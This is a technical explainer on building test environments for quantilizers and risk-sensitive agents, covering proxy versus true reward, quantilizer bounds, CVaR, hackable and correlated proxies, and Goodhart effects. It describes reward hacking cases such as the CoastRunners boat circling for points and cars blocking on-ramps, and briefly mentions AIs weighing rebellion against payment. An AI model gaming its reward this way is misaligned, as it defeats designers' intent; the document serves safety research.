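# Environments for testing quantilizing and risk-sensitive agents: how a benchmark can reveal over-optimisation and reward misspecification

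## Proxy rewards, quantilizers and risk-sensitive agents

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the *agent* learns how to act from a numerical reward. People write that reward, or train another program to compute it, and they often get it slightly wrong, so that some behaviour scores well without being what they wanted. Researchers have proposed agents that ought to do less damage when this happens. One is the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better-scoring actions within behaviour that people already trust. Another is the *risk-sensitive agent*, which gives extra weight to a choice's possible bad outcomes. Both have a good deal of mathematics behind them, but to find out whether they help in practice, researchers need simulated tasks with a known flaw in the reward, where they can compare these agents with an ordinary one that seeks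 the highest score.

### Environments, policies and two kinds of reward

The standard formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, r, H\rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, $A$ is the set of actions open to it, $T$ is a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, $r$ is the reward function, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in a run. The agent acts according to a *policy*, which assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state (and time step). The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one run. Where a task has no fixed end, researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps ahead by $\beta^k$, with $\beta$ below 1, so that the sum stays finite. The same policy can produce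 different returns on different runs because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance.

This formalism does not specify where $r$ comes from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants, from the *proxy reward*, which the designer writes down. The agent receives only the proxy, and the designer hopes that an agent optimising it will also do well on the true reward.

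OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

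The learning algorithm in CoastRunners had not malfunctioned. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that makes a hard task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a special form in which, roughly, a loop back to the starting point earns nothing overall. In CoastRunners, such a loop earned reward. Any difference between proxy and true reward that can change which behaviour is best is a *reward misspecification*, and behaviour like the circling, which scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward, is an *exploit*. An agent that always takes whatever has the highest expected proxy reward is a *maximiser*. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss. A weak agent can therefore look safe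 in a test merely because it failed to find the exploit.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* $D$, a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. A $q$-quantilizer ranks those actions by expected proxy reward $U$ and samples from the top fraction $q$.

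The exact definition has to deal with the action that straddles the cut-off. Go down the ranking from the top until the probabilities under $D$ add up to at least $q$, and call the action where this happens $a^*$. In a form equivalent to the one that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses, the quantilizer's probabilities are

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } a^* \\ 1 - \sum_{b \text{ above } a^*} D(b)/q & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

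As an invented example, suppose there are ten ways of driving the boat, each with probability 0.1 under the base distribution. Nine finish the race and earn 1, 2, and so on up to 9 points of proxy reward; the tenth circles in the lagoon and earns 10. At $q = 0.2$ the quantilizer keeps the top two, the 9-point finish and the circling, and picks each with probability 0.5, five times its probability under the base distribution.

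The factor of five is $1/q$, and no action's probability can increase by more than that factor. For actions above the cut-off, the probability is multiplied by exactly $1/q$, by definition. For $a^*$, the actions down to and including it hold at least $q$ of the base probability, so $D(a^*) \ge q - \sum_{b \text{ above } a^*} D(b)$. Dividing by $q$ gives $D(a^*)/q \ge Q_q(a^*)$. Hence $Q_q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action.

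Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a hidden cost, some harm that the proxy reward leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted behaviour. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions carry it, but the cost must be non-negative, or the middle inequality fails. The protection also depends on the base distribution. At $q = 0.01$, a disaster that trusted behaviour causes once in a million choices can occur at most once in ten thousand, while one it causes once in fifty can become certain. If the true reward is $U - c$ and the base distribution's expected cost is $k$,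 the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - k/q$. Whether this guarantee is useful depends on how the proxy and true rewards differ, which is the subject of the next section.

In the boat example, suppose the designer loses 12 points, which the game does not record, whenever the boat fails to finish. Under the base distribution, the boat circles instead of finishing in one run out of ten, so the expected hidden loss is 1.2 points.

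| $q$ | Expected proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then falls. Any optimisation past that peak is *over-optimisation*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. A quantilizer with a middling $q$ helps most when the true reward rises and then falls. Even then, the designer has to choose $q$ carefully, because at $q = 0.2$ the quantilizer earns less true reward than the trusted behaviour it started from.

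At $q = 1$, no action falls below the cut-off, so the quantilizer reproduces $D$ and is called the *imitator*. As $q$ goes to 0, it settles on the best-scoring action in the support of $D$, the set of actions to which $D$ gives nonzero probability. A true maximiser is not restricted to this set, so it may choose an action that no trusted agent would ever take.

Instead of picking at random, an agent could maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for unusual actions. Carey argues in the post *When to use quantilization* that such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed action, and if that action has a hidden cost, there is no randomisation to reduce the expected cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to argue for randomising. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely fine, whereas hard optimisation may end up choosing only among bad ones.

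Taylor also showed, in a September 2015 post, that a quantilizer maximises expected proxy reward subject to a worst-case limit on expected cost. Suppose a designer knows only that actions drawn from a trusted distribution $D$ have an expected hidden cost of at most $k$, and wants the agent's expected cost to be at most $k/q$ whatever the cost function turns out to be. If the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $S(a)$, and all the cost falls on that action, the cost of $a$ can be as high as $k/D(a)$, which makes the agent's expected cost $k\,S(a)/D(a)$. The limit therefore holds for every possible cost function only if $S(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action. Under that cap, the agent maximises expected proxy reward by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a $q$-quantilizer does.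 If an agent gives any probability to an action outside the support of $D$, its expected cost has no bound.

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is a little harsh, given that Carey trained approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks, but practical obstacles remain. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. In tasks with many steps, the "actions" in the definition are best read as whole policies, and a base distribution over policies is harder to obtain than one over single moves.

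### Risk-sensitive agents

A maximiser compares choices by their average outcome. A risk-sensitive agent also considers other features of the distribution of outcomes, and usually gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.

One is *concave utility*, where the agent maximises the expected value of $u(x)$. Here $x$ is the outcome and $u$ is an increasing function to which each further unit of $x$ adds less than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an agent that maximises expected money takes it. With $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the certain $40 has utility 6.3 and the gamble only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount with the same utility, is $25.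 Several utility functions are in use, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that exponential utility is so common that many authors mean exactly that by "risk-sensitive". For mild risk aversion, using exponential utility amounts to ranking policies by their mean return minus a multiple of the variance.

The other is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR: the average outcome in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Suppose one policy returns 10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, while a safer policy always returns 3. The risky policy has the better mean, 4 against 3. At $\alpha = 0.2$, though, the worst fifth of its outcomes is half −50 and half 10, so its CVaR is −20, and an agent that maximises CVaR takes the safe policy. At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR is just the mean, and as $\alpha$ goes to 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.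 (Much of the literature measures costs instead of rewards, in which case the bad tail is the upper one.)

CVaR can also be described in a way that resembles a quantilizer. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that CVaR equals the expected outcome after an adversary reweights the probabilities, raising none by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. In the example, the adversary raises the probability of −50 from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives $0.5 \times (-50) + 0.5 \times 10 = -20$. A $q$-quantilizer reweights under the same kind of cap, but it shifts probability towards its own actions with high proxy reward, while the CVaR adversary shifts it towards outcomes with low reward. The quantilizer's expected proxy reward is therefore the average over the best fraction $q$ of the base distribution, whereas CVaR is the average over the worst fraction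 $\alpha$ of outcomes.

Chow and colleagues prove that minimising the CVaR of total cost also protects against errors in the agent's transition probabilities, within a budget that the adversary must spread over the whole run. This makes the agent robust to a wrong model of the world, but not to a wrong reward. If circling in the lagoon brings a high score on every run, the scores have no bad tail, and a CVaR agent will circle just as a maximiser would.

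Risk aversion bears on misspecification once the agent is uncertain about the reward itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build an agent that treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It infers a probability distribution over possible true rewards, draws a sample of candidates from it, and plans for the worst of them. They point out that planning for the average candidate would waste the exercise, because it gives the same behaviour as a single averaged reward function. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies CVaR across the candidate rewards and lets the designer mix caution with ambition, by maximising

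$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is how well policy $\pi$ does if the reward is $R$. The mixture is there because pure caution can produce nonsense, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede a related fault in their own agent: it stays away from unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

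Quantilizers and risk-sensitive agents require different knowledge. A quantilizer limits how far the agent departs from known behaviour. It needs a base distribution in which the harm is rare, but no theory of what is wrong with the proxy reward. A risk-sensitive agent discounts choices that might be bad. It doesn't need trusted behaviour, and may act in ways nobody has tried if the choice looks acceptable across the possibilities it considers. However, it has no defence against a possibility that it leaves out.

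*Risk-Averse AIs* proposes another use for concave utility. It argues that an AI with the wrong goals but diminishing returns to resources would often prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. Researchers have begun training language-model agents to be risk-averse in this way. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that the training also strengthened the agents' preference for short-term reward. It therefore cautions against deploying the method as a safety layer before researchers understand how risk aversion is linked to other preferences.

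### Telling the agents apart

A test environment is useless if all these agents behave the same way in it. They behave differently in a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A text generator can give three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy combines the true reward with a spurious feature that is strong in the rare answer, which gives proxy rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the generator's ordinary output, proxy and true reward are positively correlated, so a designer who checked a sample would probably be satisfied with the proxy.

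The maximiser gives the rare answer every time and earns a true reward of 0.4. The imitator averages 0.743. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ gives the first answer 96 per cent of the time and the rare one 4 per cent, for an average of 0.88. Suppose the risk-sensitive agent is unsure about the reward, with 98 per cent credence on the proxy and 2 per cent on the true reward. If it ranked answers by their average over the two rewards, it would still choose the rare one (0.635 against 0.626 for the first answer). If it ranks them by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, the rare answer scores 0.544 and the first answer 0.62, so it chooses the first answer and earns 0.9.

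Small changes can remove the differences between the agents. At $q = 0.02$ the quantilizer gives only the rare answer, as the maximiser does. The CVaR agent also gives only that answer if it has no doubt about the proxy. A test therefore needs an exploit that the maximiser can find but the base distribution seldom produces, and the risk-sensitive agent must have some uncertainty about the proxy.

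The benchmark also has to score the agents on a true reward that they cannot see. The maximiser ranks first of the four agents by proxy reward, at 0.64, and the imitator ranks last, at 0.552, but the maximiser ranks last by true reward. The true reward must stay out of tuning as well as training, because an experimenter who tries ten values of $q$ and keeps the one with the best true reward has optimised the agent for the quantity the test was supposed to hide from it.

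## How the proxy reward and the true reward should differ

Hiding the true reward from the agents is not enough to make a test informative. If the true reward may differ from the proxy in any way, no agent is guaranteed to do well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a model in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the agent observes. An agent's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. By the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

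The proof pairs any environment with a twin in which each state's true reward is one minus the original, and a corruption function makes the observed rewards the same in both. An agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. If the original is the environment with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the agent's regrets in the two add up to exactly that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

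Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward. The robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

Designers can also use the twin worlds to check a benchmark. If every high score in the benchmark comes from an exploit, an agent that merely avoids high scores will look safe. Designers can catch this by adding a copy of the environment, with the same proxy reward, in which the high-scoring behaviour really is good.

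Some assumption has to link the proxy reward to the true reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe from corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are corrupt. They reject the more obvious assumption that the two rewards never differ by more than a small amount. An exploit violates that assumption because the proxy reward can be high where the true reward is zero.

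### Hackable proxies and correlated proxies

One could instead require that raising a policy's expected return on the proxy never lowers its expected true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although these are worth 1 and 2 to the owner. Whether a proxy is hackable can also depend on the exact value of each room.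 If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning only the kitchen.

These verdicts hold only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may involve chance, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies equal. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and two linear functions over a region with any volume either order everything the same way or disagree somewhere. Over a finite set of policies, other kinds of unhackable pairs do exist.

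The label "hackable" excludes almost no pairs of proxy and true rewards, so it is little help to someone building a test. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only about some elaborate behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an optimiser would be unlikely to find. They add that a hackable proxy does not guarantee that any agent will hack it.

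*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more useful definition, based on how people choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behaviour and picks something that tracks the goal there. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, a policy optimised for average speed makes self-driving cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

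This definition suits a test much better because it includes both a reason to trust the proxy and a threshold for failure. The three-answer example from the previous section satisfies it, because the proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.88 over the generator's ordinary output, yet the maximiser earns less true reward than the imitator.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on true reward. Let $\Delta_U$ and $\Delta_V$ be a policy's improvement over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

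$$\Delta_V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is computed by dividing the new policy's probability of each state-action pair by the base policy's, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. The bound applies only if every state-action pair that can occur under the new policy can also occur under the base policy.

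A $q$-quantilizer never raises a probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, so its chi-squared divergence is at most $1/q - 1$. The bound therefore gives quantilizers a guarantee without any assumption about the sign of the hidden cost. In the three-answer example, the lower bound on true reward is 0.83 for the quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, which earns 0.88. The maximiser's divergence is 49, which lowers the bound to 0.37, close to the 0.4 the maximiser earns.

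The correlation between the proxy and the true reward provides no information about behaviour that the base policy never shows. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and notes that this constraint does not restrict the true reward for states and actions the base policy does not visit. If an environment's only exploit lies there, it can show that a maximiser fails, but a quantilizer would avoid the exploit at any $q$, so the test could not show how much optimisation is too much.

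### Which agent has the best guarantee

Carey worked out which strategy is safest under different assumptions about what the proxy leaves out. In a *robust reward problem*, the true reward of an action is $V(a) = U(a) + I(a)$, where $U$ is the proxy and $I$ is an *implicit reward* that the agent never sees. The agent receives demonstrations drawn from the base distribution $D$. These are *k-adequate* if $\mathbb{E}_D[I] \ge -k$, meaning that the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most $k$. The rationale is that a teacher who forgets to mention something will usually still do it right. An agent's guarantee is its expected true reward under the worst implicit reward that fits these conditions.

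| Implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most $c$ | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}c$ |
| At least $-c$, with no upper limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever has the higher guarantee | $\max U - c$ or $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |
| No limit either way | Imitator | $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ |

With an upper limit of $c$, Taylor's guarantee applies with $c - I$ as the hidden cost, and rearranging it gives the expression in the table. The expression includes $c$ because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can mask larger hidden losses in others. The boat example had $c = 0$ and $k = 1.2$, with all the hidden loss on the top-scoring action. That is the worst case, so the true rewards in the example's table are exactly the guaranteed ones. Lowering $q$ improves the guarantee only if the proxy reward rises by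 more than the penalty $k/q$ does, so the best $q$ may still be 1. If all demonstrations score about the same, imitation is the better choice. A test can therefore show a benefit from quantilizing only if its demonstrations clearly differ in quality.

A quantilizer can have a worse guarantee than both a maximiser and an imitator if the proxy can leave out arbitrarily large benefits. Suppose the boat's implicit reward can be no lower than −3 but has no upper limit, and let $k = 0$. The maximiser is guaranteed $10 - 3 = 7$ and the imitator 5.5. The quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ averages 8 points of proxy reward over the five actions it keeps. In the worst case, each of those actions loses 3, while hidden benefits in the dropped actions make the demonstrations look adequate on average, so the quantilizer is guaranteed only 5. If losses could reach 8, the maximiser's guarantee would fall to 2 and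 the imitator's would be the best.

If the true reward can be above or below the proxy reward by any amount, any departure from imitation is unsafe. An agent that departs from $D$ must take some action more often than the demonstrators and another less often. Suppose the action it favours carries a huge hidden loss and the other a huge hidden benefit, balanced so that the two cancel in expectation for the demonstrators. The agent's expected true reward can then be arbitrarily low.

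A benchmark in which the proxy leaves out only penalties thus tests quantilizers where they should, in theory, do well. To test their weaknesses, a designer could add tasks where low-scoring demonstrations contain something valuable that the proxy ignores, such as slowing down to avoid other boats. The theoretical results describe the worst case, however, and a single environment has just one implicit reward. In Carey's own experiments, quantilizing worked best on a task where it had no guarantee.

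### How the size of the error matters

Worst cases are a poor guide to accidental errors, such as those in a reward model trained on limited data. For accidental errors, it matters how often very large ones occur and whether they occur on bad behaviour.

Much of this literature goes under the name of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

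- *Regressional*: choosing high scores also selects for lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- *Causal*: an intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher alters test scores.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

Normally distributed error makes a poor test for over-optimisation. Write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when $V$ varies more than $X$, selecting for an ever higher proxy also raises the true reward without limit, even though the correlation between the two among the selected cases goes to zero. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and vary equally, the true reward rises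 on average by half a point for each point of proxy. More generally, when the proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the slope of the true reward against the proxy has the same sign as their correlation. If they are positively correlated, optimising the proxy harder therefore raises the true reward, and the environment cannot produce over-optimisation.

An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum $U$ of a true reward $V$ and a heavy-tailed error $X$ is huge, the most likely cause is an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) assumes that $X$ and $V$ are independent. It proves that when $X$ has a suitably heavy tail and $V$ a much lighter one, the average true reward among outcomes with $U \ge t$ returns to its ordinary average as $t$ grows. When $X$ has a light enough tail and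 $V$ has no upper limit, the average true reward among these outcomes instead grows without limit.

A quantilizer keeps only the outcomes above a threshold, with $q$ equal to the share of the base distribution that passes, so the theorems describe quantilizers as $q$ goes to 0. With independent heavy-tailed errors, a very selective quantilizer ends up no better or worse than the imitator.

These results are limits, and they can be misleading about the values of $q$ used in practice. In an invented example, true reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise, with standard deviation 0.3 for nine actions in ten and about 4.9 for the other one in ten. Nothing marks which actions are noisier.

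| $q$ | Quantilizer's average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 |

Because the tails are light and the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward must eventually rise again, but it returns to 1.22 only once the quantilizer keeps fewer than one action in a billion. Over any practical range this is over-optimisation, and a designer could use such a mixture to produce it.

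Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a different safeguard, a penalty for a trained model's KL divergence from the original model. Developers usually apply it in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where they train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy may earn no more true reward than the original model, an outcome they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

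Suppose one output in a billion scores above 1,000 on the proxy. Raising the share of those outputs to one in a thousand adds about 1 or more to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. If the tail is heavy enough that one output in $10^{18}$ scores above a million, raising that share to one in a million adds as much to the average, at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so it can stay small even when a rare event's probability is multiplied by a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could multiply that probability by at most 100. The chi-squared divergence is also sensitive to such increases, and is about 1,000 in the first case. An environment with heavy-tailed errors can therefore distinguish a quantilizer from an agent with a KL penalty, though the two might look much alike in other environments.

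With light tails, capping the KL divergence caps the average proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed with no upper limit, gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found in 1 per cent of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain less than 0.03 in average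 reward.

This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards rather than the errors, and their search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other researchers had already seen true reward fall when language models optimised small reward models hard. That should not happen in the limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because text that the reward model scores too highly may have features people dislike.

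The reassuring result can fail when the error depends on the true reward, even if the proxy is right on average for every level of true reward. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when the true reward is beyond 1 in either direction, and otherwise has mean 0 and variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with middling true reward and large positive errors, and the average true reward among them goes to 0.

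Large errors in the proxy reward do more damage when they fall on bad behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a progression in which optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi's results complicate this. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the true reward is small. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A designer therefore has to specify how the error depends on the true reward as well as how large it can get. A benchmark meant to show the true reward falling below the imitator's should place the large errors on bad behaviour.

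### An agent that knows how the proxy errs

One objection is that an agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's error does not need to quantilize, because it can work out the expected true reward of each action, given its proxy score, and choose the best action.

The objection is right when the agent knows how the proxy's errors are distributed. In the example with noisy actions, an agent that knows the two noise levels and their frequencies can calculate that expected true reward peaks at about 1.7, for a proxy score near 2.4. At a score of 5 it is only 0.2, because an action that scores so high is almost certainly a noisy one. With plenty of actions to choose from, the agent picks one near 2.4 and beats the best quantilizer, which averages about 1.2. The true reward also doesn't fall short of the agent's estimate on average, even though the agent picks the action with the highest estimate,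 because the error is already included in the calculation.

The outcome depends on the agent's beliefs, though. An agent that thinks all the noise is small will expect true reward to rise steadily with the score, so it will choose the highest score it can find. If that score is 10, its true reward will average 0.4. An agent that spreads its belief over several candidate rewards and maximises their weighted average still has this problem, because it will accept a lower value on the correct candidate whenever the others gain enough.

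Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do badly even if it maximises expected *true* reward and treats observed reward only as evidence. Their agent knows that only a few states are corrupt and that high-reward states are common, and it can move freely between states. Once it has visited every state, it has nothing more to learn, so it settles on the one that looks best given its beliefs. But the same observations could come from an environment in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. With ten states at risk of corruption, the agent's long-run loss in that environment is 0.9 per step, where the maximum reward is 1.

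This is again a worst case. On average over its own beliefs, the agent does as well as any agent could, so the theorem does not refute the objection, but it does show that the agent's performance depends on beliefs that the observed rewards cannot correct. A quantilizer needs weaker assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues find that it may cope better when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones.

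A test environment must therefore keep the agent from forming correct beliefs about the proxy's error. If the designer tells the agent how the proxy fails, or lets it learn this from repeated runs scored by true reward, a plain maximiser of expected true reward should win, and we learn nothing about quantilizers from the comparison.

Information about the true reward can also leak through the feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state's reward while the agent is in a different state, for instance from a supervisor or a story. If reports from at most $q$ states are false (here $q$ is a number of states, not a quantilizer's fraction), and the agent can get reports on the shower from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote reveals the shower's true reward. Decoupled feedback is a good way to build a safer agent, but in a test of quantilizers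 it removes the difficulty under study.

Risk-sensitive agents need some uncertainty about the reward to act on, which makes it difficult to withhold beliefs about the reward from them. The experimenter can give them a set of candidate rewards broad enough to include the true one, without indicating which it is. A second agent should receive the same set and maximise the average reward over it. If the two agents do equally well, the benefit came from the candidates rather than from risk aversion. Demonstrations can also reveal something about the true reward, as when people avoid the lagoon. A quantilizer uses them only as a base distribution, so the same demonstrations should also go to an agent that can use them as evidence about the reward.

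## The base distribution and how often it contains the exploit

A quantilizer can choose only behaviour that its base distribution contains, and it can raise the probability of that behaviour by a factor of at most $1/q$. What a test reveals therefore depends on the probability $p$ that the base distribution produces the exploit. If $p$ is large, the trusted base distribution already does harm, and quantilizing makes it worse. If $p$ is zero, the quantilizer never uses the exploit, whatever the value of $q$, so its good results are no evidence that $q$ was well chosen.

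### The ratio of p to q

Suppose every exploit has a higher proxy reward than every honest action. The quantilizer fills its top fraction from the best-scoring action downwards, so it takes in the exploits first. If $q \ge p$, it keeps all of them, divides their total probability by $q$, and fills the remaining $q - p$ with the best honest actions. If $q < p$, the exploits take up the whole fraction. The quantilizer therefore picks an exploit with probability

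$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right),$$

which is as high as the $1/q$ guarantee allows.

The quantilizer's chance of picking an exploit depends on where exploits fall in the ranking. If they are equally common at every level, it picks one with probability $p$ whatever $q$ is. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about corrupt states: if the environment placed them at random, an agent would gain nothing by randomising. Randomising helps because false rewards tend to be in the states a reward-seeking agent would choose. If enough honest behaviour outscores the exploit, a small $q$ excludes the exploit altogether.

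In a worked example, honest actions have a proxy reward equal to their true reward, and under the base distribution this reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Exploits score above 1 on the proxy and have a true reward of −10. For $q \ge p$, the quantilizer picks an honest action with probability $1 - p/q$. It draws these from the top $(q-p)/(1-p)$ of all honest actions, and the top fraction $f$ of a uniform distribution averages $1 - f/2$. The expected true reward is therefore

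$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\right)\left(1 - \frac{q-p}{2(1-p)}\right) - \frac{10p}{q}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ this gives:

| $q$ | Chance of an exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 0.7% | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −10 |

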